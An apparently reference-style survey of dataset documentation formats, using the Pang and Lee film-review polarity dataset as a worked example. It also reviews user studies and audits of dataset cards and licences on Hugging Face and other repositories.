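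The datasheet describes six things as unknown to its authors: the collection tools, who collected the data and what they were paid, the dates of collection, any ethical review, confidential material and export controls. This wording is better than "unknown" because it leaves open the possibility that Pang and Lee know. The answer on whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the reviewers is only "N/A", so a reader cannot tell whether there was no analysis or the question seemed irrelevant.

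Other descriptions of the dataset include details missing from the datasheet. Machine Learning Mastery, a programming tutorial site, quotes a passage, apparently by Pang and Lee, that describes 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews by 312 authors, all written before 2002. The even split matters because a program that always guesses "positive" would score 50% here, but might score much higher or lower on the newsgroup as a whole. The date would also have partly answered one of the six unknowns, since the question on dates covers both when the material was written and when it was collected.

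The datasheet also dates version 2.0 to 2014, although the tutorial gives 2004, the year of Pang and Lee's paper on it. Secondary descriptions can be wrong too. *Movie reviews with polarity from Pang and Lee (2004)*, a help page for the text analysis package quanteda, wrongly describes the reviews as "manually classified". A consumer who relied on that page would not think to look for half-star errors.

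### A Label for one use

The Label and the NIST document below are illustrations made for this reference. Neither the Data Nutrition Project nor NIST wrote or approved them.

This Label uses the second-generation format of Chmielinski and colleagues. Its use case is comparing methods of classifying film reviews, and the prediction is whether a review is strongly positive or strongly negative. Alerts are yellow if the problem has a known remedy and red if it doesn't.

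| Colour | Alert | What the consumer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The dataset has no reviews with middling ratings, apart from a few errors, so a test on it does not cover mixed opinions | Nothing within this dataset |
| Red | Nobody tested whether the reviews are representative | No known remedy |
| Red | The reviewers received no notice and did not consent | No known remedy |
| Yellow | The raw files contain names and email addresses | Use the processed files |
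| Yellow | Some lukewarm reviews have a negative annotation | Check the ratings in the raw files and remove these reviews |
| Yellow | Early versions left some star ratings in the text, where a model could read them | Use version 2.0 |
| Yellow | One author may have written up to 40 reviews, so a model could learn that person's style | Keep each author's reviews together, in either the training or the testing data |
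| Green | The reviews are in English and date from before 2002 | No action needed |
| Green | Pang and Lee ask users to cite their paper | No action needed |

All of this except the date comes from the datasheet or follows from it, but a consumer would have to read all four pages to find it. The half-star problem, for example, is in the middle of a long answer on preprocessing, and the answer about errors only refers back to it. The Label puts the problem next to its remedy, as in the New York housing example from Consumer Reports.

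Writing the alerts and choosing their colours takes judgement that the datasheet does not supply. Two of the remedies conflict, because grouping reviews by author requires the names in the raw files, while under the privacy alert the consumer should use the processed files. A careful labeller would suggest replacing each name with a number and then deleting the names. The lack of consent is marked red because nobody can fix it now, but it may matter less to a student comparing two methods than to a company building a product.

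If a bank wanted to sort customer complaints instead, the main warning would be that the dataset contains only film reviews. That warning does not appear above because it would be pointless for someone classifying film reviews.

### A document under NIST's default profile

The same facts fit into the profile by Amironesei and Dunietz as follows. The table leaves out some optional and recommended fields.

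| Field | Entry | Status for this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 2,000 English film reviews from a newsgroup, each annotated as positive or negative | Required |
| Version and release date | 2.0, released in 2004 | Required, because outsiders can obtain the dataset |
| Documentation version | 1.0 | Required |
| Intended task | Predicting whether a review is positive or negative | Recommended |
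| Licence | None, but Pang and Lee ask users to cite their paper | Recommended |
| Rightsholders | The reviewers, unless otherwise stated | Recommended |
| Sensitive data | Reviewers' names and email addresses in the raw files | Required, because the dataset is known to contain them |
| Sampling procedure | At most 40 reviews per author, otherwise arbitrary | Optional |
| Consent procedures | None | Probably optional |
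| Annotation | A program converted star ratings and sometimes missed half stars | Recommended |
| Data validation | Nobody tested whether the reviews are representative | Required, because the dataset has a defined task |
| Incident reports | None known | Recommended, because the dataset is already in use |
| Funding | The National Science Foundation and four other sources | Optional |

The names and email addresses make the sensitive data field compulsory, whereas the creator of a datasheet may skip any question. However, a creator who documented only the processed files could argue that the requirement did not apply, so the document should specify which files it covers. Even the processed reviews name directors and actors, and the example in the datasheet is a harsh review of a John Sayles film. Amironesei and Dunietz do not include personally identifiable information in their list of definitions,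 so it is unclear whether a public figure's name in a review would count.

The stated task also makes the validation field compulsory, and the illustration may not meet this requirement. The field is for test results, but the datasheet states only that nobody tested whether the reviews are representative. A strict assessor could decide that this is not a result and reject the document, although the entry is its most candid. The best solution would be to run a test, such as having two people read a random sample of the reviews and report how often they disagreed with the annotations. That would not establish whether the reviews are representative, but it would show how common the half-star errors are.

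Information about consent is easier to leave out, because many researchers would say that copying public posts does not require consent, which would make the field optional. A document could then conform without mentioning that nobody asked the reviewers for permission. It could also omit the star-rating rules, the cap on reviews per author and the funders, all of which the datasheet includes.

### The formats side by side

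| | Datasheet | Second-generation Label | NIST default profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Ideally the creator, though outsiders wrote this one | The Data Nutrition Project, with the dataset's owner | The organisation that provides the dataset |
| Main reader | Creators and consumers | Data specialists choosing a dataset | Anyone, including the general public |
| Length | 50 questions, four pages for the polarity dataset | An overview, the alerts for one use and a longer third page | 71 fields, most of which the creator can omit |
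| Structure | Questions in seven groups, with prose answers | Badges, coloured alerts and descriptions | Named fields under seven headings |
| Compulsory items | None | None stated | Four in every case, others under certain conditions |
| Unknowns | The creator writes "unknown" or skips the question | No separate colour until the third version | "Unknown" is explicitly acceptable for some dates, and many other fields can stay empty |
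| Machine readability | Prose with no set file format | An interactive web page | Recommended, but with no set file format |
| Outside checking | None | Some, because an outside project helps to write it | None, though others could set up certification |
| Cost | The creator's time, with no estimate | Specialists' time and access to the data, with no estimate | Staff time that usually rises with the level of detail, with no estimate |

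The lack of cost estimates makes it hard to recommend a format to a small team, and the number of questions is a poor guide to cost. *Data Tools*, a newsletter article, counts 51 questions in the Label Maker, slightly fewer than other accounts do and almost the same as in a datasheet. But many of the datasheet's questions need only a fact, such as who funded the dataset, while writing a good alert for a Nutrition Label requires working out how that fact affects a particular use.

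The order of work probably matters more. A thorough datasheet provides most of the information needed for the NIST fields and most of the raw material for a Label. Writing a datasheet from a Label or a minimal NIST document would be much harder, because they leave out too much. Amironesei and Dunietz similarly observe that extensive documentation takes more resources at first but can make later documentation easier.

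None of the three formats is well suited to searching thousands of datasets with software. Croissant, a machine-readable format covered in a later section, addresses that problem.

### Questions that disappear in conversion

The datasheet and NIST's profile overlap on most basic facts, but each has prompts that the other lacks.

| Subject | Datasheet | NIST default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of the people who collected the data | Question | No field |
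| Notice to the people in the data | Question | No field |
| Withdrawal of consent | Question | No field that describes it |
| Whether the raw data still exist | Question | No field |
| Availability of the preprocessing software | Question | No field |
| Offensive material | Question | No field |
| How others can contribute to the dataset | Question | No field |
| How much of the data is synthetic, and how the creator generated it | No question | Recommended if there is any |
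| Cryptographic signature | No question | Optional |
| Incident reports | No question | Recommended if the dataset was already in use |
| Version of the documentation | No question | Required |
| Who wrote the documentation | No question | Optional |
| Checks on the documentation's accuracy | No question | Recommended |

Most of what the NIST profile lacks concerns the people behind the data. Its payments field covers only what consumers pay for the dataset. The field on annotators covers their role and how far they agreed with one another, but not their wages. It is less clear whether the profile covers withdrawal of consent. The title of one governance field, "Consent and Data Rights Obligations", could easily include it, but the description beneath mentions only how the creator obtained consent. NIST could fix this by rewriting one sentence.

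The conversion would also remove some of the polarity datasheet's statements that information is unknown. The datasheet shows that Gebru and colleagues tried to find out what the collectors were paid and could not, but the NIST document does not mention pay, so a reader has no reason to think that anyone looked.

NIST's additions are more useful for keeping track of a dataset over time. A cryptographic signature lets a consumer check that a downloaded file matches the one the creator released, which would help against the tampering that worries Appel. The field on synthetic data covers program-generated material, which was a minor concern for film reviews from before 2002 but is a serious one for recent collections of web text.

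In a January 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues answered "Unknown" to the polarity datasheet's question about how to contact the dataset's owner. The final version gives web addresses for both Pang and Lee. Neither datasheet has a version number, so someone with a copy of the older one could not tell that a better answer existed.

The Label is harder to compare in this way. Its third page, which borrows heavily from datasheets, can hold much of the same detail. The alerts page leaves out anything the labeller considers irrelevant to the chosen use. The datasheet's nearest equivalent to the Label's remedies is a question about what a consumer could do to reduce risks. For the polarity dataset, the answer was only that the risk was minimal.

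Creators can add whatever a format leaves out, but people filling in a form tend to answer only what is on it. A creator with something awkward to disclose can therefore choose whichever of the three formats has no question about it.

### One account in three layouts

All three versions of the polarity dataset's documentation rely on what Pang and Lee wrote about their own data. Gebru and colleagues took their answers from the dataset's web page, a paper and the text files that came with the data. In their 2020 draft, they warned that a datasheet was not meant to verify what a dataset contains. Copying the answers into another format does not verify them either. If someone had filled in the NIST document from the datasheet alone, they would have entered the wrong year, 2014, as the compulsory release date, and the entry would have looked as official as a correct one.

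The Label has a small advantage because its makers normally have access to the data and could count the authors or look for leftover star ratings. But the format does not require them to, and the illustration above did not involve opening any reviews.

None of the formats repairs the data, either. The lukewarm reviews still have negative annotations, and the addresses are still in the raw files. Pang and Lee made the improvements recorded in the datasheet: in later releases, they removed the non-English reviews and the leftover ratings, and fixed cases where the program had cut too much text. Documentation helps a consumer choose the corrected version, and it may prompt a creator to look for more errors.

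## Studies of people writing and reading dataset documentation

A warning in a dataset's documentation helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. There is much less research on whether people do so than on what the documentation should contain. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI data, models and methods, but only 22 papers with evidence on how documentation works in practice. They chose papers for relevance and did not try to count every one, so the ratio is rough. Both work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which favours more documentation, yet they say there is limited evidence that it improves how organisations manage AI.

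### Noticing a problem

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd's 2020 doctoral dissertation, contains the most direct test of a datasheet on its readers and led to an article in 2021. In July 2020, Boyd recruited 23 people who built machine-learning models or worked with training data. Twelve had jobs in the field and eight were students. Their experience ranged from about a month to 15 years and averaged three and a half years.

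Each participant received a brief from an invented chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to find faces in its security footage, then recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Participants also received 171 photographs of faces, a set that Boyd had deliberately skewed. About 71% showed people who appeared to be men, and 89% people who appeared to be white.

Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. Boyd wrote it using the real documentation of the photographs' source collection, but changed some details so that nobody could look up the original. According to the datasheet, the website that the photographs came from had mostly white and male users, and the people in the pictures had not necessarily agreed to have them published.

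Participants had about 25 minutes to explore the material and plan what to do while thinking aloud. Boyd recorded their voices and screens and noted when each person first mentioned an ethical problem with the task. She then interviewed them, starting with indirect questions, such as what other data they would want, and ending by asking whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. This order let her distinguish people who raised a problem unaided from those who needed a hint.

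| First mention of an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

64% of those with a datasheet raised a problem unaided, compared with 33% of those without. The difference is large, but the groups are small. If the datasheet had made no difference, at least seven of the 11 people who raised a problem would have been in the datasheet group by chance about 15% of the time.

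By the end of the interviews, all 12 people without a datasheet had also named a problem. They evidently knew enough to see one, so the datasheet probably helped the other participants by bringing problems to mind while they worked. A single direct question was enough to do this for five of the 12. Boyd suggests that employers ask such questions at irregular intervals, because people who hear the same question at every meeting may get used to answering "no".

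Boyd could count only what people said. A participant might have noticed the shortage of women but kept quiet, thinking it irrelevant to a technical exercise. Some remarks were hard to classify. She counted it when someone called face recognition "scary", but not when someone mentioned a troubling use without objecting to it. This didn't affect the totals, because everyone who made an ambiguous remark later made a clear one, but she could not reliably measure how long people took to notice problems. Her claim that engineers with datasheets noticed problems "earlier" therefore means that more of them did so before the interview.

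The conditions favoured the datasheet, which was complete and candid and disclosed two of the problems that Boyd had planted. Ten of the 11 people who received it read at least part of it, although three first remarked on its length and turned to something else. The protests after the killing of George Floyd had put race and policing in the news, which may have made both groups more alert than usual. None of the participants was Black.

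In the recordings, one participant dismissed answer after answer in a datasheet with "don't care". Then the participant reached the question about whether anyone had analysed the impact on the people in the photographs, saw that the answer was no, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". The participant might not have noticed a blank answer. Another participant took the datasheet's existence as a sign that someone had already discussed the concerns. This participant still read it critically, but a busier reader might not have.

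### Choosing a dataset

Boyd's participants had only one dataset, so she could not test whether a datasheet leads people to choose a better one. The closest evidence is that four participants, all with the datasheet, suggested looking for a replacement. But they had no manager or deadline, and they had nothing to lose by suggesting a new dataset to a researcher. One participant without a datasheet went further and considered stopping the project.

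Participants also disagreed about the remedy. Four wanted the people in the photographs to resemble the shops' customers or the local population, while four wanted equal numbers from every group. One thought the photographs should match the criminal population, which could have built the bias of past policing into the software. Two considered darkening pictures of light-skinned people, but one dropped the idea after realising that facial features also differ. Some of these participants had learned what was wrong from a datasheet, but the datasheet didn't describe a suitable dataset for a jewellery shop.

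The Label is meant to give that kind of advice, but it has less evidence to support it than the datasheet does. Winecoff and Bogen classify both papers that introduced versions of the Label as "feasibility analyses", meaning that someone applied the format to a dataset without testing it on practitioners. They describe no controlled study of the Label. Researchers could run a basic one without much difficulty by giving developers a task and five datasets, showing Labels to half of the developers, and recording which dataset each person picked.

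Readers without technical training have more trouble. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which such readers used a model's documentation to assess the model's risks, and many could not correctly say what the model was for. One participant expected to "lose patience after 30-40 seconds" if the information was hard to find. Documentation with fifty answers in prose would not suit that reader. Specialists also differ in what they want to know. When researchers designed documentation for healthcare data, machine-learning experts cared most about the dataset's contents, while healthcare experts wanted to know about the diagnoses and how the data had been collected.

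### Downloads after better model cards

The closest study to a field trial tested documentation for models, not datasets. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues picked 42 popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Each had either no model card or one of at most 100 words. A coauthor who worked for Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

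Liang and colleagues posted the cards in two batches in November 2022. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card. The estimated effect is the difference between two changes:

effect = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

T₁ and T₂ are the average downloads of the models with new cards, before and after the cards were added. C₁ and C₂ are the same averages for the comparison models. Liang and colleagues first divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate the results. Subtracting the comparison models' change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a week of low downloads.

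In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models, so the larger batch showed no effect. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Across all 42 models, the average rise was about 12%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving, on 24 November that year, fell within three weeks of both batches, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. The difference is at least as likely to be due to chance, as Liang and colleagues partly concede when they mention the small sample.

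Even a solid result for models would apply only partly to datasets. Downloads measure popularity, and good documentation should sometimes reduce it. If a card for a set of skin images warned that nobody had recorded skin tone, some developers should choose another dataset. Developers can often test a model on a few examples, but may discover a flaw in a dataset only after training on it, if ever. Documentation could therefore matter more for datasets. It is also harder for an outsider to write, because a Hugging Face employee could not find out in 40 minutes what the people in a dataset had agreed to.

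### Changing a dataset and reducing harm

One of the main hopes behind the datasheet was that dataset creators would find problems while writing it, when they could still fix them. The evidence that this happens is limited and mixed. Winecoff and Bogen cite research in which documentation helped teams think together about categories such as gender and decide how to annotate them, which changed the data itself while changes were still easy to make.

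They also describe an ethnographic study of an organisation at work, which found the opposite. Staff who annotated data recognised that people's identities were complicated, but the organisation still sorted people into racial categories that could not overlap. What the business wanted largely determined what the staff documented. A form can prompt an annotator to question a category, but the annotator may have no power to change it.

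There is even less evidence on whether documentation reduces harm to the people a model affects. Boyd measured remarks and Liang and colleagues measured downloads, and neither studied the effects of a model in use. A proper study would have to compare products built with and without good documentation and count their errors for different groups. It would take years, and many other differences between the products could affect the result. Gender Shades led companies to improve their software, but it did this by publishing the software's error rates, so it isn't evidence about the effect of dataset documentation.

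### What practitioners write when asked

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied the documentation that working practitioners produce, whereas Boyd's participants read a datasheet written by a researcher who wanted it to be good. In the summer of 2020, they interviewed 14 people at one large technology company, including data scientists, software engineers and a project manager. Between two interviews, they asked each person to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset he or she had recently used.

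Two of the researchers had co-written *Datasheets for Datasets*, but the team says this study was not an evaluation of it. They gave participants all the questions at once in a 15-page Word document, with no advice on when to answer each one. The datasets already existed, and the participants were unpaid volunteers with other work to do. Even so, the exercise resembles what happens when a company tells its staff to document something at short notice.

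Only one of the 11 datasheets that Heger and colleagues analysed had consistently detailed answers. Most people answered the yes-or-no part of a question and ignored the request for a description that followed, which suggests that rewording the questions after the 2018 draft had not solved the problem. When they did not know an answer, they tended to leave a blank or write that they were unsure. Only one person asked a colleague to confirm an answer.

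Participants answered the questions about harm least well. When asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for, five people gave some form of "no", and others listed only what company policy or regulations forbade. One objected to speculating about harm because people could abuse any data. Most participants wanted to know whether they had permission to use a dataset, and few considered whether using it was a good idea. Several saw the connection between the questions and possible harm only after the interviewers pointed it out.

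Participants also had difficulty when the form's assumptions did not fit their data. Heger and colleagues had asked for datasets that rarely change, but 10 of the 14 participants chose ones that grow continuously. One wondered what collection dates to give, since collection had begun when the company was founded and never stopped. Others had combined several sources and did not know at which level to describe the data.

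No single participant knew enough to document a whole dataset. Those who prepared data for models knew little about its collection, and those who collected it knew little about later processing and annotation. This supports NIST's advice to divide the work and appoint a documentarian. The participants also wrote mainly for themselves and didn't explain terms that nobody outside their team would understand.

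Participants expected documentation to save them from answering the same questions repeatedly, preserve what departing colleagues knew and help newcomers. One team had already started keeping its own short datasheets after an otherwise useful dataset turned out to be unusable because nobody had recorded its provenance. But people at the same company admitted that colleagues glance at a wiki page and then arrange a meeting to ask about it.

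They instead wanted a shorter form that hides irrelevant questions, offers menus in place of free text, and is built into the software they already use. They also wanted to search the answers, follow links to the code that produced the data, and have as much as possible filled in automatically. Winecoff and Bogen report some support for building documentation into existing software. Practitioners who had to document in a separate tool made more errors and noted fewer ethical considerations than those whose usual tools had documentation built in.

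Like Gebru and colleagues, Heger and colleagues opposed full automation. They would have software fill in simple facts and attach copies of legal approvals, and would add a note to each of the other questions explaining why the answer matters. For example, a creator who reports that a dataset identifies people by age or gender might get advice on testing whether a model works equally well for each group. This is a sensible compromise, although the interviews cannot show that it would produce better answers.

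### Time and incentives

There are few estimates of how long dataset documentation takes, and they cover different tasks. Most participants in the study by Heger and colleagues spent between 30 minutes and three hours on the exercise. The one who wrote detailed answers spent five to six hours, but only one or two of those hours were on the datasheet questions, and the rest were on recording where the information was already kept. Winecoff and Bogen cite two to three hours for one of Bender and Friedman's data statements, excluding the time needed to gather the facts.

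Spending a few hours on documentation adds little to the months that a dataset can take to build, but the hours add up in a large organisation. Documenting 500 datasets at three hours each would take 1,500 hours, most of one person's working year, and the documentation would need updating afterwards.

The people who document datasets also seldom benefit from the work themselves. "My job is to ship stuff," one participant told Heger and colleagues. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." The researchers also cite a survey in which about 60% of data scientists, on average, expected others to reuse their datasets, yet between a quarter and a third did not even add column headings.

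Chang and Custis (2022) heard similar complaints from practitioners at a wider range of employers. For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, they interviewed 24 practitioners in 11 countries, at large corporations, smaller AI companies and consultancies. Both researchers worked for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. All 24 practitioners already worked on documentation, so they were probably keener on it than most of their colleagues, but a lack of incentives was still among the most common problems they described.

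The obstacles varied with the employer. A start-up founder called documentation a "luxury", and a chief technology officer said the board would rather pay for another data scientist than for a risk manager. Some clients asked consultants for thorough documentation, and others told them not to bother. Large companies had so many models that they struggled to decide which to document first, and the people who understood the older ones had often left.

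Nine of the 24 used published templates, usually after adapting them, and one team had shortened a template because it had too many questions. As in the study by Heger and colleagues, questions about future misuse were especially hard to answer. The difficulty therefore probably comes more from the questions themselves than from one company's culture.

Chang and Custis also collected remedies for neglected documentation. Some employers refused to launch a product without documentation or made it a required deliverable. Others made it a task in the work plan, so that engineers got credit for finishing it. Many practitioners kept rough notes as they worked and tidied them up later. These methods are plausible because they address the reasons people gave for neglecting documentation, but the evidence that they work is the word of those who use them. Partnership on AI's *Current Challenges of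 Implementing Documentation* adds that managers find it harder to secure money and staff for documentation when no customer or auditor demands it.

Poor incentives to write documentation also affect the people who rely on it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, who named documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine-learning systems into use. According to that study, the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

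### Drafts by language models

These interviews took place before practitioners could easily ask a chatbot to fill in a datasheet. Some of those who complained about the time it took would surely have done so. Winecoff and Bogen warned in 2024 that people with too much to do may get around a manual process with "unaccountable automation" of their own, and a hurried engineer using a chatbot to fill in a datasheet fits that description.

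A draft written by a language model could improve on much of the documentation Heger and colleagues received. The model can explain a team's jargon, write a full description where an engineer would write "yes", and point out blanks. The risk is greatest for the questions about people. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* presents a method that extracts "social concerns", including bias, representativeness and privacy, from existing descriptions. If a dataset's creators never considered who was missing from their data, their description will contain nothing on the subject to extract. The model may then leave the answer blank, which is useful, or write a general paragraph about bias that would fit almost any dataset.

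A fluent draft could be worse than the curt answers of 2020 because it can hide how little thought went into it. Readers can see that "no" or "I'm unsure" reflects little thought, and a bare "no" made one engineer in Boyd's experiment uneasy. To find out whether drafts help, researchers would need to have creators document the same datasets with and without them, check the answers against the files, and record whether anyone went back and corrected the data.

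## How complete published dataset documentation is

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence tag, the short entry on a dataset's page that names its licence. Figures like this come from audits, in which researchers examine documents that dataset creators have already published. Audits can cover far more datasets than interviews or experiments, but most are better at detecting missing information than wrong information.

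### Scoring a document

An auditor chooses a sample, such as the 100 most downloaded datasets on a website, and lists the items that good documentation should include. The auditor then scores each document and compares groups, such as popular and unpopular datasets. The simplest score is a proportion:

completeness = items present ÷ items that apply

Suppose the list has 39 items, five of which apply only to data about people. If the documentation for a set of flower photographs includes 17 of the other 34, it would score 50%. If the auditor wrongly counted the five items about people, such as consent, it would score 44%.

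A score like this counts "The data may contain biases" the same as a full breakdown of who is in the dataset, so some auditors also grade depth. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards on Hugging Face and separated detailed entries from those that only mentioned a subject. But a detailed entry can still be false. Someone has to check it against the data or another source, as Bandy and Vincent did for BookCorpus, and few people can do that for thousands of datasets. Licences are easier to check because an auditor can compare the tag on a website with what the creator wrote elsewhere.

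### Licences and training data in 2026

The latest audits mostly cover licences and whether developers name their training data. Jewitt and colleagues found that 7.1% of Hugging Face models list their training datasets in the site's metadata. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports dataset information for 39.35% of about 98,000 models. (A bill of materials is a list of the components that went into a product.) The figures probably differ because the samples do, but most models in both samples lack this information.

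A dataset with a licence tag may still lack the documentation its licence requires. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people reuse material if they keep the licence text and any copyright notice with it. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets with permissive tags. They found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among software applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both.

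An auditor who counted only licence tags would have rated all these datasets as complete. The missing licence text is a fairly small fault, because anyone can look up the MIT licence and the tag shows which licence the uploader intended. A missing copyright notice matters more, because the consumer cannot tell who gave permission.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, which followed in July, the team traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence. BookCorpus, one of the unlicensed datasets, reached 1,695 applications. The team also describes a popular language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has an Apache 2.0 tag. Nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and three have share-alike terms, which require adaptations to keep the same terms.

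In chains where every link had a licence, share-alike terms lasted from dataset to application only 4.7% of the time, compared with 95.1% for permissive terms. A single popular dataset can appear in thousands of chains, so 62.3% is not the share of datasets without a licence. The 4.7% figure also does not mean that the other developers broke the law. An application's licence may cover only its own code, and it is legally unsettled whether a model must carry over the terms of its training data. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked tags, not legal status. They did establish that a developer who reads only the last tag in a chain will usually miss the restrictions at the start of it.

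### Wrong licences as well as missing ones

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers that includes lawyers, has done the most to test whether licence information is accurate. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) examined 1,858 text datasets that developers use to adjust language models after their initial training. They searched papers, code repositories and dataset pages for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen, then compared it with the licence entries on three websites. The results for Hugging Face as of 2023 were as follows.

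| What the manual search found | Tagged for commercial use | No licence given | Tagged non-commercial or academic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 | 677 | 3 |
| No licence found | 164 | 395 | 11 |
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 122 | 217 | 93 |

Hugging Face listed no licence for 1,289 of the datasets, or 69%, but the team found one elsewhere for 894 of these. The creators of those 894 had supplied a licence, but it was lost when someone copied the dataset to another site. Licences were also missing for 72% of datasets on GitHub and 70% on Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their code and data.

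Wrong licence tags are more dangerous than missing ones. Of the 462 datasets tagged for commercial use, 122 (about a quarter) were restricted to non-commercial or academic use. A company that filtered Hugging Face for commercial data would have downloaded these too. Longpre and colleagues suggest that uploaders often mistook the licence on a dataset's code for the licence on its data.

They also report that Hugging Face was "too permissive" in 27% of cases, but that figure includes the 217 datasets with a restrictive licence and no tag, and a missing tag does not give anyone permission. Some of the restrictions are also debatable. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' output to build competing models. The team counted these terms as a non-commercial licence, but noted that they may not bind people who did not generate the output themselves.

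*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a later audit of 3,916 datasets, found no licence or statement of intended use for 19% of the text datasets, 14% of the speech datasets and 36% of the video datasets. This audit also examined the terms attached to each dataset's sources. For instance, 71% of the video and 69% of the speech came from YouTube, whose terms prohibit outsiders from collecting material automatically.

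By quantity, 79% of the text, 55% of the speech and 65% of the video came in datasets whose licence was permissive or unspecified even though at least some of their sources had restrictions. A few huge datasets can dominate percentages like these, but the figures still show a problem that checking licence tags would miss. A website can copy a creator's licence exactly and still mislead users if the creator had no right to offer those terms.

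Some of the initiative's members later co-wrote *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which reports that data transparency has declined among models on Hugging Face.

### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

The dataset card, the description on a dataset's Hugging Face page, can document much more than the licence. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, describe how they designed its template, starting from Bender and Friedman's data statements and from model cards. They tried a draft on a dataset of sentence pairs and revised it after comments from that dataset's creators and Hugging Face staff. The revised template has five sections.

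| Section | What the card's author describes |
|---|---|
| Dataset description | A summary, the tasks it supports and its languages |
| Dataset structure | An example instance, the fields, and the training and testing splits |
| Dataset creation | Why it exists, its sources, the annotation process and any personal information |
| Considerations for using the data | Social impact, biases and other limitations |
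| Additional information | Who made it, the licence, how to cite it and who contributed |

The template has no separate entry for consent or for unsuitable uses. Its designers knew that whoever uploads a dataset may not have created it and may not have the facts, so they filled the empty sections with "More Information Needed", hoping that somebody would replace it later. The placeholder makes the gap more explicit than a blank would, but an auditor's program that only checks for text under a heading could count it as an answer.

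Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face as of 16 March 2023. Of these, 7,433 (30.9%) had a dataset card with content, 6,578 had an empty card, and the rest had none. The site was doubling in size about every 18 weeks, so these figures describe a much smaller collection than today's.

The team's program searched each card for the exact section titles and checked whether text followed. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had all five sections filled in, compared with only 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. A card with the same information under different headings would have failed this test, so the 7.9% figure may be somewhat too low.

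The popular cards also gave most of their text to two sections, description (36.2%) and structure (33.6%). The considerations section, where a consumer would look for warnings, took up 2.1%. (Yang and colleagues at one point describe the 2.1% as the share of cards that have the section, which cannot be right if 86 of the top 100 completed every section.) Length alone does not establish quality, but quality ratings were also low. When five people scored 150 randomly chosen cards out of 5 points, even the best-scoring aspect, the description of the dataset, averaged only 2.92. Preprocessing averaged 1.21, and guidance on using the data averaged 1.14.

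### What creators leave out

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, describe the gaps in more detail, although the study first appeared in 2023 and its data are older. They read the documentation of 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. For each dataset, they marked 39 items, most of them from the datasheet, as present, absent or not applicable. Very few datasets had more than half of the items that applied to them.

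| Item | Datasets that included it |
|---|---|
| Tasks that people had already used the dataset for | 95% |
| What an instance is | 92% |
| Licence or terms of use | 79% |
| How the creator collected the data | 53% |
| When the creator collected the data | 19% |
| Consent, for the 38 datasets about people | 5% |
| Unsuitable uses | 2% |
| Ethical review | 1% |
| A list of corrections | 0% |

Heger and colleagues found a similar pattern in their interviews, where participants also answered the questions about harm least well. Dataset creators say much more about how to use the data than about where it came from. The list itself lowers the scores slightly because it includes three modules from the 2018 Nutrition Label (pair plots, the probabilistic model and ground truth correlations) that were missing from all 100 datasets. A perfect datasheet without these modules would have scored about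 92%.

Some of the largest differences were between websites. All 25 datasets on OpenML had information about missing values, compared with none on Hugging Face. Every dataset on OpenML and at UC Irvine had licence information, compared with only 48% on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to the sites' metadata, since creators tend to supply whatever has a fixed place on the page. This suggests that repository designers, and conference organisers who require machine-readable fields, can get creators to document at least simple facts.

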